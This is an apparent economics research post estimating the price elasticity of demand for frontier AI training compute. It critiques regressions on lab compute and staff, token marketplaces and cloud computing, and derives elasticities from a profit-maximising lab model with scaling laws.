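$$\varepsilon_h = \varepsilon\,[1 - (1-\lambda)^h]$$

If the long-run elasticity is 1.5 and λ is 0.3, the measured elasticity is 0.45 after one year, 0.77 after two and 1.25 after five. A study that stopped after two years would find demand inelastic, even though a permanent price cut would eventually raise spending.

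The response also depends on how many labs the price change affects. A single lab given a discount could respond strongly within months by outbidding others for existing chips. All labs together cannot do this, so an equal price cut across the market would mostly create a waiting list until suppliers could meet the extra demand.

### Why an expected price fall delays purchases

Labs that know a better chip is coming have a reason to wait. Suppose a lab would normally buy 100 units of compute a year, and 150 if the price halved, which is an elasticity of 0.58. If it hears that the price will halve next year and delays buying 30 units until then, it buys 70 units this year and 180 the next. A study comparing the two years would measure an elasticity of 1.4, more than twice the true value, because it would count the delayed purchases as extra demand.

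The effect is smaller when a lab has more to lose by waiting. A lab that expects a rival to release a better model within months may buy today's chips even though next year's will be cheaper. The pattern of sales before Blackwell fits early buying better than waiting.

Expected price declines also make long rental contracts cheaper per year than short ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the price of a megawatt of AI computing at about $40 million a year for contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year for five-year contracts. If rents fall by a third each year, in line with the recent 49% annual improvement in chips, a five-year contract should cost about 53% of the current short-term price, or $21 million a year. The expected decline can account for most of the difference. The rest may come from a temporary shortage, or from five-year contracts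 signed before short-term prices rose.

Contract length matters for any study of price, because a lab that moves from five-year to six-month contracts may appear to pay two to four times as much for compute when the higher price also covers flexibility.

### A study that could measure the elasticity

A workable study would follow about a dozen labs every quarter, from at least two years before a price shock to three years after it. The November 2026 rule is a reasonable candidate, since it may lower Nvidia rents for American labs. Labs that train mainly on Nvidia chips should benefit more than labs that train mainly on TPUs, because moving training software from one kind of chip to another takes time. For lab i in quarter t, the study would estimate

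$$\ln C_{i,t+h} - \ln C_{i,t-1} = \alpha_i + \tau_t - \varepsilon_h\,(\ln P_{i,t} - \ln P_{i,t-1}) + u_{i,t+h}$$

C is the compute a lab uses for research and training, and P is the price of one more useful FLOP. α<sub>i</sub> allows each lab its own growth rate, and τ<sub>t</sub> removes anything that affects all labs equally, such as a breakthrough in agents. The instrument for the price change is s<sub>i</sub> × Z<sub>t</sub>, where s<sub>i</sub> is the share of the lab's training done on Nvidia chips in the year before the rule, and Z<sub>t</sub> is the Nvidia capacity that Chinese renters give up in each quarter. Estimating the equation for values of h from zero to twelve quarters would show how the response builds up. The price cut would have to last, because a lab won't plan a new data centre around a brief dip in rents.

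Price surprises would be more informative than total price changes. According to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026), the exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents that month. Once these contracts trade actively, researchers could compare each quarter's rent with its earlier futures price. For example, an H100 might rent for $2.80 when the futures price for next quarter is $2.50. If the rent then falls to $2.00, the total drop is 29%, but the surprise is only the 20% drop from the futures price.

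The study would still rest on the strong assumption that, without the rule, the usual difference in growth rates between Nvidia-based and TPU-based labs would have continued. Researchers could check whether that difference was stable in the years before the rule. With only a dozen labs, a single large contract or failed training run could change the result, so they should repeat the estimate, leaving out a different lab each time.

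Public estimates of training compute are too imprecise to measure the response to a shock of this size. If Nvidia rents fell by 20% and TPU prices did not change, comparing a lab that uses Nvidia chips with one that uses TPUs, based on today's public figures, would give an elasticity estimate with a standard error of about 6. Researchers would need the labs' own records of how many hours they used each type of chip, for what purpose and at what utilisation. They would also need the price, signing date and length of each contract, and labs rarely publish any of this.

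Records of unfilled orders would be especially valuable. If a lab asked for 50,000 chips but the supplier could deliver only 30,000, the amount the lab wanted at that price appears in its original order, not in its purchases.

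## What regressions on AI labs, cloud computing and language-model tokens find

Researchers without access to the labs' records have run regressions on public estimates of how much compute the labs used and what they paid for it. They have also studied markets with better data, such as cloud computing and the sale of tokens from finished models.

### Compute and staff at four labs

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the closest thing to a demand regression for frontier labs, though it was written to study whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without extra chips. That depends on how easily labs can substitute research work for scarce compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated how the mix of the two changes with their relative prices.

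In their model, a lab combines research compute, K, with staff, H, and chooses the cheapest mix that produces a given amount of research. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant, the cheapest mix satisfies

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Here w is the wage, r is the price of a FLOP, and γ reflects how important compute is to research. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, the lab uses about σ% more compute per employee. If σ is above 1, compute and staff are substitutes, and compute takes a growing share of the research budget as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute's share shrinks.

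A second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with a lab's largest models. What counts is then the number of near-frontier experiments the lab can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, C. The equation gains a term:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = a + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln C$$

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and compute prices from cloud rental rates. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor. Each lab has its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences between them. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses:

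| Sample or method | Observations | Basic version | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

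The standard errors account for uncertainty in the underlying data, except in the last row. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, which is fair for the second version, where the estimates are all close to zero or negative. In the basic version, however, calculating the compute price differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from strong substitutes to slight complements.

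### What the two coefficients measure

Labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it as one third of training compute for every lab in every year. They took the ratio from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Because the basic regression uses logarithms, dividing by three changes only the constant, and the regression relates training compute per employee to the relative price of staff and compute. This makes it more relevant to frontier training than Whitfill and Wu intended.

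It is also close to a growth ratio. The equation has no time trend, and training compute rose enormously over the decade, so the coefficient is roughly

$$\hat{\sigma} \approx \frac{g_C - g_H}{g_A + g_w}$$

where g<sub>H</sub> and g<sub>w</sub> are the logarithmic growth rates of staff and wages. Suppose that a lab's training compute grows 4.4x a year, its staff 1.5x, its wages 1.1x and its FLOP per dollar 1.38x. The formula gives 2.6, however the lab responds to price. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, and the analyst counts this as cheaper compute, the figure drops to 0.7.

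Dividing compute by headcount removes one confounder. If new investment leads a lab to double both its staff and its compute, compute per employee stays the same and the estimate is unaffected. But much of the growth in demand favoured compute over staff. The scaling-law papers, for example, gave labs a reason to train larger models with the same number of people. In the regression, that change is counted as a response to cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the problem, noting that the growth of training compute over time explains much of the variation in their data.

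The second regression has a more basic flaw. Because research compute is C/3, the logarithm of training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting it from both sides leaves

$$\ln H = a' - \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + c\,\ln C$$

Least squares gives exactly the same σ in this form. The estimate of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, means that at a given level of training compute, a lab has about 0.1% more staff when wages are 1% higher relative to the price of compute. Because the regression holds training compute fixed, it can't show how labs change their training compute when the price changes. It fits the data very well, with an R² of 0.98, partly because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

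Adding training compute to the basic version lowers the coefficient from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu argue that the coefficient should not change if the basic version is correct. But the drop doesn't help to choose between the two versions, because training compute is also the numerator of the ratio that the regression explains. The test would be reasonable with separate data on research compute.

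The fixed ratio also implies that every lab could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The true ratio may also be far from one third. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. The Information's "training" category presumably includes more than final runs.

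An error in the ratio of research to training compute does not bias the basic estimate if the error is the same every year. But if the ratio actually tripled over ten years, while wages rose by a third a year relative to the price of compute, the estimate of σ for research compute would be about 0.4 too low.

Commenters on an early version of the study made a related objection, that its method undercounts research compute. The method puts OpenAI's research compute at about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for 2023 and 2024, which would have cost around $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that the gap does not bias the estimate as long as it is unrelated to relative prices. That is correct, but the condition is strong, because labs may run more unreleased experiments when compute gets cheaper.

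Another objection was to the assumption that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips every year. A fast-growing lab may be unable to hire good researchers quickly enough, and it may get a discount for buying chips in bulk. Its mix then depends on hiring limits and discounts as well as wages and chip prices. Those limits and discounts have probably changed since 2014, when DeepMind was the only one of the four labs in the data.

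The instrument in the last row of the table does not solve these problems. Local wages affect what a lab pays its staff, not what it pays for compute, so the result applies to compute prices only because the model assumes that a 1% rise in wages and a 1% fall in the price of compute have the same effect on the mix of staff and compute. Local wages also tend to rise over time, so the instrument may share the trend that causes the problems. Even a perfect estimate of σ would give only part of the price elasticity, since it leaves out how much more research a lab does when compute gets cheaper.

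### Tokens from open models

The market for tokens offers far more data. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers can send requests to hundreds of language models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used this variation to estimate

$$\ln Q_{imt} = -\varepsilon\ln P_{imt} + \text{controls} + \text{fixed effects} + u_{imt}$$

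Q is the number of tokens that provider i served of model m on day t, and P is its price per input token. The controls are the provider's speed, its delay before the first token, and the longest text it accepts. Fixed effects are separate constants for groups of observations, so that the regression compares prices only within each group. All three versions use the same 32,539 observations:

| Separate constants for | Elasticity | Standard error |
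|---|---|---|
| Each day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Each day and each model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each day, and each provider of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first version compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. The second version removes this difference in quality by comparing only providers of the same model, and the elasticity almost doubles. This increase suggests that a regression can greatly understate the effect of price when a higher price also buys a better product. The third version also removes lasting differences between providers, such as reputation, and daily changes in a model's popularity.

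The sample contains only open models because closed ones cost nearly the same from every provider. The final estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so demand could be inelastic even for an individual provider.

### Why the market-wide response is smaller

When one provider cuts its price, some of its new business comes from rivals. When every provider cuts its price equally, nobody has a reason to switch between them, and only new use remains. Let d be the share of a provider's extra tokens that comes from other providers or other models. For small price changes, the elasticity of the whole market is

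$$\varepsilon_{\text{market}} = (1-d)\,\varepsilon_{\text{provider}}$$

With a provider elasticity of 1.11, the market elasticity is 0.56 if half the extra tokens a provider sells after cutting its price would otherwise have been bought from rivals, and 0.22 if four fifths would have been. The market elasticity exceeds 1 only if that share is below a tenth, which is hard to believe because the providers sell the same model.

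This is why Demirer and colleagues doubt that cheaper tokens raise total spending in the short run, as the Jevons paradox would require. Their argument is sound if 1.11 is right, but that figure is strangely low for a choice between suppliers of the same product. If customers shopped around freely, a small discount should attract a large share of them. Many developers may not check prices, or may take weeks to switch. If the provider elasticity over several months were 5, the market elasticity would be 1 even if four fifths of the response came from customers switching providers.

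OpenRouter's software chooses a provider for each request, partly on price, unless the developer specifies one. Some of the measured response to price therefore comes from the software's routing rule, and labs use no equivalent rule when they choose the size of a training run.

The regression also cannot detect the gradual growth in use that a general fall in prices might cause. If all the providers of a model cut their prices together and its use doubles, the model's constant for each day absorbs the increase. The Jevons paradox depends on this market-wide response, which Demirer and colleagues accept could be much larger over several years. They find that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, but users moved to better models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed.

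A journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), no longer mentions price elasticities in its abstract. A passage that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* describes firms using lower prices to buy "better, not just cheaper, AI". Frontier labs may similarly use cheaper compute to train a more capable model, but they do so by buying more FLOP, whereas a token customer can switch to a better model without buying more tokens.

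### Two other views of token demand

Another study of OpenRouter, Lisk (2026), finds similar elasticities, but they depend heavily on an assumption about market size. It uses a model of how customers choose among products, which requires assuming the size of the potential market, including people who currently buy nothing. Reducing the multiplier for market size from 2.0 to 1.5 raises the average elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10, which changes estimated demand from inelastic to elastic. Lisk is more confident that customers switch more readily among open models, or among closed models, than between the two groups.

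Spending records from the payments company Ramp show that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Between the start of August and early September, it fell 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. In August, the top 1% of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10%. If the prices they paid also fell by between 22% and 38%, their implied elasticity was between 0.6 and 0.8.

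That calculation treats the average price as outside customers' control, but it partly depends on which models they choose. Ramp's chief economist attributes the decline both to price cuts by the labs and to customers moving to cheaper models. If a company replaces all its $1 tokens with the same number of $0.50 tokens, its average price and its spending both halve, so its elasticity appears to be zero even though no seller has changed a price.

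OpenAI's 80% cut in the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would be a better test. A researcher would need to know how much use of Luna grew, and how much of that growth replaced use of other models.

None of these figures is an elasticity for training compute. A lab facing inelastic demand for tokens could still buy much more training compute when it gets cheaper, if a larger model would win customers from competitors.

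### Cloud computing and ordinary computers

Cloud customers are more like AI labs because they buy computing power itself. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016) found that demand was extremely inelastic for servers, whether companies bought or rented them, and modestly elastic for public clouds. Hull and Sattath report the cloud elasticity as 1.2, for Amazon's EC2 service in 2013.

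A company that moved its software from its own servers to Amazon's added to the demand for cloud computing without necessarily doing any more computing. The elasticity of 1.2 probably includes such moves, so the elasticity of computing as a whole was likely lower. A study of AI labs that covered only rented chips would have the same problem. When rents fall, a lab may rent more and build less, which would appear in the data as extra demand.

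Newer cloud estimates are lower. Jin, Peng and Wang's *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (2026) finds average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, according to Hull and Sattath. Virtual machines are the slices of a server that cloud companies rent out. These are own-price elasticities, which measure how demand for one group responds to its own price. They too can include switching, so a general price cut should raise total use by less than these figures suggest. But a firm may need months to rearrange its software, so its eventual response could be stronger than its first one.

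Brand and colleagues' *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (2025) finds an elasticity of about 0.5, according to Hull and Sattath. It covers both on-demand machines and spot machines, which are usually cheaper but which the cloud company can take back at short notice. AI labs face a similar choice between long contracts and short-term capacity, but unreliable capacity is of limited use for a large training run, which needs thousands of chips working together for months.

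One category of large customers in Jin and colleagues' data was an exception, with an elasticity slightly above 1, and this may be the most relevant cloud result for frontier labs. Companies with large cloud bills have more to gain from adjusting their plans when prices change, and frontier labs' bills are among the largest. Their elasticity could therefore plausibly be above the usual cloud range, but a single category is weak evidence, and large customers may differ from small ones in other ways.

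OpenStax's textbook gives an elasticity of 1.44 for ordinary computers, which means that halving the price multiplies purchases by 2.7. Part of that response can come from people who would not have bought a computer at the old price. Frontier training has far fewer potential new buyers. If the price of a $400 million training run halved, few companies could afford to spend $200 million on one model, so most of the response would have to come from the labs that already train at that scale.

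### Values that energy models assume

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* adds AI to a model of the American energy system and measures AI output in FLOP. It uses a central elasticity of 0.7 and also tests 0.2 and 1.2. Its reasoning draws on earlier research into internet services and Bitcoin adoption, neither of which involves anything like a training run.

Changing the elasticity in the model changes electricity demand by less than 5%. This suggests that the price barely changes in these scenarios, which hold the energy needed per FLOP fixed. With a constant-elasticity demand curve, raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 1.2 changes demand by 5% only if the price has moved by about 10%. The study presents the small effect as evidence that demand responds weakly to price, but the elasticity is an input to the model, so the result can't be evidence about its value.

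Chip prices have moved far more. If price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year for five years, the lower price would raise compute use 1.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.2 and 11-fold at 1.2. The assumed elasticity would be one of the most important numbers in such a forecast.

Income matters much more in the study's own scenarios. Raising the income elasticity (the percentage by which demand grows when the economy grows by 1%) from 2.5 to 3.5 increases electricity demand by about 150% by mid-century. This is in effect a demand shift at an unchanged price, and its size also comes from an assumption.

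### From many small buyers to a few large ones

Most token and cloud customers can change what they buy within days and in small amounts, while frontier labs plan their clusters years ahead. Short-run estimates from the token and cloud markets are therefore a poor guide to how a lab will eventually respond to a change in price.

Total demand for tokens responds less to price than a single provider's sales do, because some of those sales move from one provider to another. Rivalry between labs could have the opposite effect, making their total demand for compute respond more than one lab's would if only its price changed. Suppose a lab would enlarge its training run by 1% if it alone got a 1% price cut, and that it also adds 0.3% for every 1% its rivals add. If all the labs get the same cut, each run grows by about 1.4%. Rivalry could also weaken the response, if a lab that sees its rivals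 expand decides that the market has become too crowded.

The response is also hard to measure because there are few buyers and each invests in large steps. For example, if the underlying elasticity is 1, a 10% price cut makes each lab want about 11% more compute. If every lab can only keep its cluster as it is or double it, and the labs are spread evenly between one doubling and the next, each has a 15% chance of reaching the point where it doubles.

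Among thousands of cloud customers, those chances would average out, and a regression would find an elasticity close to 1. With five labs that decide independently, there is a 44% chance that none of them doubles and the measured elasticity is zero, a 39% chance that exactly one does and it is 1.3, and a 17% chance that two or more do and it is at least 2.6. Even with perfect data and no confounders, a researcher could learn little about the elasticity of these five labs from a single price cut.

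## Deriving the elasticity from a lab's profit motive

Researchers who can't observe how labs respond to a change in the price of compute can still calculate how a profit-seeking lab should respond. Hao and Merrill model a single lab that trains a language model and sells its tokens. Their results relate the best size of a training run to the number of FLOP a dollar buys, which implies a price elasticity, though they don't state one.

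### The lab's choices

The lab chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens to sell, t. The quality of its model is

$$q = \min\{a\,n^{\alpha},\; b\,d^{\beta}\}$$

Here a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data, and α and β are the scaling exponents. Returns diminish because both exponents are below 1. At α = 0.3, doubling the parameters raises quality by 23%, and only if the data grows too, since the smaller of the two terms sets the quality. Published estimates of both exponents lie between about 0.2 and 0.4. Hao and Merrill set α equal to β, so the lab keeps parameters and data in a fixed ratio, d = ρn, and training compute grows with the square of n.

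The price the lab can charge per token depends on how many customers find the model good enough for their needs:

$$p = \omega f(q) - \delta t, \qquad f(q) = \frac{1 - q^{-\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

ω sets how much customers pay for quality, and δ sets how far the price must fall for the lab to sell more tokens. γ describes how customers' requirements are spread out. At γ = −1, they are spread evenly, so each unit of quality adds the same amount to the price. At γ = 0, f(q) becomes ln q, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. At γ = 1, the price levels off as quality rises, because a good model already satisfies nearly everyone.

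Training takes 6nd FLOP and serving takes 2n FLOP for every token sold. If a dollar buys E FLOP, which Hao and Merrill call hardware efficiency, the lab's profit is

$$\pi = t\,[\omega f(q) - \delta t] - \frac{6nd + 2nt}{E}$$

For any model, the most profitable number of tokens to sell is [ωf(q) − 2n/E]/2δ. Substituting this and d = ρn leaves only the model's size to choose:

$$\pi(n) = \frac{1}{4\delta}\left[\omega f(a n^{\alpha}) - \frac{2n}{E}\right]^2 - \frac{6\rho n^2}{E}$$

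The lab picks the size at which this profit is highest.

### From hardware efficiency to an elasticity

Because E is the inverse of the price of compute, the exponent on E in a formula for training FLOP is the price elasticity. Hao and Merrill prove a limit on how fast the best training budget can grow with E, in dollars. Multiplying by E converts it to FLOP:

$$\text{dollars} \lesssim E^{\frac{1-\alpha\gamma}{1+\alpha\gamma}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{FLOP} \lesssim E^{\frac{2}{1+\alpha\gamma}}$$

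With α at 0.3, the upper bound on the growth exponent for FLOP is 1.5 at γ = 1, 2 at γ = 0 and 2.9 at γ = −1. These bounds don't show that demand is elastic, even though all three are in the elastic range, because a lab whose compute grew only with E<sup>0.9</sup> would satisfy them too. Hao and Merrill expect that a tighter bound is possible.

Solving for the best model size directly, which the paper does not do, gives a range below each ceiling. Where a lab falls in the range depends on how much of its compute goes to serving customers. The figures assume that α is 0.3 and that the model's quality is already high:

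| γ | Training takes nearly all compute | Training and serving take equal compute | Serving takes nearly all compute (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

In the row for γ = 0, the elasticity is about 1 if serving costs are negligible, because the value of an extra FLOP falls by about half each time the lab doubles its run. If serving costs limit the model's size, halving the price lets the lab double the number of parameters. It then also needs twice as much data, so training compute quadruples.

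Based on estimates drawn from its prospectus, Anthropic spent 1.6 to 4 times as much on serving customers as on final training runs in the first half of 2026. At γ = 0, that implies an elasticity of about 1.3 to 1.5. If all of Anthropic's research compute counts as training, serving costs are about a third of training costs, and the elasticity falls to 1.1.

The published proof has a gap when γ is negative, because the inequality it uses is then true for a model of any size. Solving the problem directly shows that the ceiling still holds in that case.

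Nobody has measured γ, and Hao and Merrill choose 0 only as a weak default. They also discuss Sam Altman's claim that the value of greater intelligence is "super-exponential". This claim is hard to translate into their terms but might correspond to γ below −1. At γ = −2, the elasticity would be between 2.5 and 5. In this model, demand for training compute is inelastic only if γ is positive and serving takes a fairly small share of compute.

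### When data is the limit

A lab may also run out of training data. If it can get at most D tokens, the best model size in Hao and Merrill's analysis is (b/a)<sup>1/α</sup>D, which does not depend on the price of compute. The elasticity is then zero, so halving the price halves the training bill.

A lab could reach this point quickly. Suppose it trains on 10 trillion tokens, 15 trillion exist, and its elasticity is 1.2. If the price of compute halves, the lab buys 2.3 times as much compute, which means about 1.5 times as many parameters and 1.5 times as many tokens. It would then be using all the data, so further price cuts would not enlarge its run.

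The sudden drop to zero comes from the assumption that extra parameters are worthless without extra data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula fitted to real training runs, a larger model trained on the same data still improves somewhat. Hao and Merrill calculate an elasticity of substitution of 0.76 between parameters and data under this law, compared with zero in their own model. Putting the Chinchilla law into their profit calculation with a fixed amount of data gives a price elasticity of demand of about 0.8 to 0.9 at γ = 0. This estimate assumes the law still holds for models much larger than their data would normally justify.

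Labs can also use cheaper compute to generate synthetic data or to do reinforcement learning, which depends less on existing text. A shortage of data probably lowers the elasticity, perhaps to below 1, but not to zero.

### Comparing the model with actual growth

Hao and Merrill use their ceilings to check whether labs are spending too much. They take three annual growth rates from Epoch AI: 1.37x for hardware efficiency, 3x for algorithmic efficiency and 5x for training compute. At γ = 0, their ceiling is 3 × 1.37, or 4.11x a year. Training compute is growing faster than that, so they conclude that its growth isn't profit-optimal unless γ is about −0.77 or lower.

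But this comparison mixes dollars and FLOP. Hao and Merrill define training cost as 6nd/E, so their 4.11x ceiling applies to dollars, while Epoch AI's 5x applies to FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, which is below the ceiling. Converted to FLOP, the ceiling is 4.11 × 1.37 = 5.6x, which is still above the observed 5x. The paper's figures therefore do not show excess spending at γ = 0.

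A problem with the algorithmic efficiency figure works in the opposite direction. A 3x gain normally means that a lab needs a third of the compute to reach the same quality. In the model, the compute needed for a given quality is proportional to (ab)<sup>−1/α</sup>, so a 3x saving requires the product ab to grow by only 3<sup>0.3</sup>, or 1.39x. Hao and Merrill let it grow by 3x, which would be a far larger saving. Here is how the ceilings on annual spending growth change:

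| Calculation | γ = 0 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.1x | 7.6x |
| Arithmetic redone with α = 0.3 | 4.1x | 8.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency also converted | 1.9x | 2.9x |
| Hardware efficiency also updated to 1.49x | 2.1x | 3.4x |

After both conversions, actual spending growth of 3.5x again exceeds the ceiling, even at γ = −1. The ceiling at γ = 0 is also sensitive to small changes in γ, since the paper's general formula gives only about 1.4x a year when γ is very close to 0.

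The calculation keeps ω and δ fixed, which assumes that new customers arrive only in response to better models or lower prices, so it doesn't show that labs are overspending. Better models explain some of the rapid revenue growth that You and Bye found at OpenAI and Anthropic, but businesses were also learning to use the models they already had. When γ = 0 and serving is cheap, the best training budget is roughly proportional to the size of the market, so growing spending 3.5x a year would maximize profit if the market also grew about 3.5x a year.

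The model also implies that a lab should spend no more than about 30% of its revenue on training at γ = −1, and that this limit is lower at γ = 0 or above once quality is high. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its final training runs probably cost 4–9% of that, well within the limit, but all of its research compute cost about 40%. The model leaves out experiments and covers only one period, so we can't use it to determine how much a fast-growing lab should spend now to earn revenue later.

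### If hardware stops improving

Hao and Merrill also consider an argument by the researcher Tim Dettmers that physical limits will soon halt hardware progress. With E constant, their published ceilings fall to 3x a year at γ = 0 and 4.66x at γ = −1, so they agree with him that 5x growth would exceed the profit-optimal rate. The units match here because a lab that gets no more FLOP per dollar has to raise spending fivefold to raise compute fivefold. Converting algorithmic efficiency as before lowers the ceilings further, to 1.4x and 1.6x.

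These ceilings again assume a fixed market. If demand instead kept shifting at its recent pace and the elasticity were 1.2, an end to the 49% annual improvement in chips would slow the growth of training compute from 5x to about 3.1x a year. The elasticity would not change, but labs would have no more price falls to respond to.

### What competition would change

Hao and Merrill assume that their lab has a monopoly, which real labs do not have. Competition affects the size of a training run more clearly than it affects the elasticity. If rivals halve the profit that a lab can earn at every level of quality, the lab trains a smaller model, but its returns diminish at much the same rate, so it responds similarly to a price cut. If customers switch to whichever lab has the best model, a small lead in quality becomes more valuable. Returns to scale then diminish more slowly, as they would with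 a lower γ, and the elasticity rises.

There is some evidence that labs do not set prices as monopolists. A monopolist never sells at a price where demand for its product is inelastic, because it could earn more by selling less at a higher price (Angrist 2024, *Labor Demand*). Several estimates of the elasticity of demand for tokens are below 1 in absolute value. Either competition keeps prices below what a monopolist would charge, or the estimates miss part of customers' response.

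### Adding researchers to the model

The lab in Hao and Merrill's model buys only compute. Real labs also pay researchers, and cheaper compute may lead them to run more experiments per researcher. Economists handle this with a rule for the demand for any input, named after Alfred Marshall and John Hicks:

$$\varepsilon = s\,\eta + (1-s)\,\sigma$$

Here s is compute's share of total cost, η is the elasticity of demand for the lab's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs. If the price of compute falls by 1%, the cost of each unit of output falls by s%, so the lab sells sη% more output and needs sη% more compute. It also substitutes compute for other inputs, which raises its demand for compute by another (1 − s)σ%.

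Compute accounted for about 70% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, based on Epoch AI's breakdown, and 53% in the first half of 2026, based on the figures that EconoTimes reports from its prospectus. For η, Hao and Merrill's model is a natural source, because compute is its only cost. With s at 1, the rule reduces to ε = η. The table uses 1.2, the value at γ = 0 when training and serving take equal compute. The values of σ cover the range that Whitfill and Wu's regressions suggest, from almost no substitution to strong substitution:

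| Elasticity of substitution | Compute is 53% of costs | Compute is 70% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Demand for compute is inelastic if researchers and compute can't replace each other, and clearly elastic if they are strong substitutes. If compute is a larger share of the lab's costs, demand is more elastic when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low, but less elastic when σ is high, because there are fewer other inputs for compute to replace.

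The middle row has some support in recent work on AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, a form that always gives an elasticity of substitution of 1. But the exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on the exact equation. He argues that if AI makes Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Such an expansion would be a shift in demand rather than a response to price.

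The rule is accurate only for small price changes. Hicks treated the cost share as constant, but Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, point out that it changes with the price unless σ is exactly 1. If compute starts at 53% of costs and its price halves, then with no substitution its share falls to 36% and the elasticity falls from 0.64 to 0.43. With σ at 2.6, its share rises to 77%, but the elasticity still falls, from 1.9 to 1.5. In both cases, the lab would respond less to a further price cut of the same percentage.

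The rule's assumptions also fit serving better than training. It requires that doubling every input doubles the output, which is roughly true of serving tokens. But a lab pays for a training run once and can then copy the finished model as often as it likes. For training, the output in the formula has to be something like research progress, and the cost share should cover only research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its entire staff, which would put compute's share near 75% and the elasticity between 0.9 and 1.6.

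### A planner instead of a company

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economy-wide model of AI automation, has a benevolent planner rather than a profit-maximising company decide how much to invest in compute, research and other capital. The planner tries to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. It counts benefits that customers enjoy without paying for them, so it would buy more compute than a company would, but it wouldn't necessarily be more responsive to price. In Hao and Merrill's model, a planner in the monopolist's place would count twice the benefit from any given training run when serving is cheap. At γ = 0, it would train with about twice as much compute, but the elasticity would stay close to 1.

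In *GATE*, a developer can also use more compute to run a model (inference) instead of doing a larger training run. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 10 to 100 replaces about a tenfold increase in training compute, within limits. Training and inference use the same chips, so when all compute gets cheaper, the cheapest mix of the two for a given capability stays the same. If only inference became cheaper, perhaps because of chips designed for it, developers would have a reason to train smaller models and run them for longer.

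*GATE* also differs from Hao and Merrill on the cost of buying compute. Their lab can buy any amount at the same price, which is realistic for a small buyer. In *GATE*, the cost of each extra FLOP rises steeply when the whole world tries to buy more at once, because chip factories and other suppliers can't keep up. Suppose that demand has an elasticity of 1.2, and that every 1% increase in purchases pushes the price up by 0.5%. If better chip designs then lower production costs by 1%, purchases rise by only about 0.75%, because the extra demand pushes the price partway back up. The price per FLOP falls by only about 0.6%, so total spending on compute still rises.
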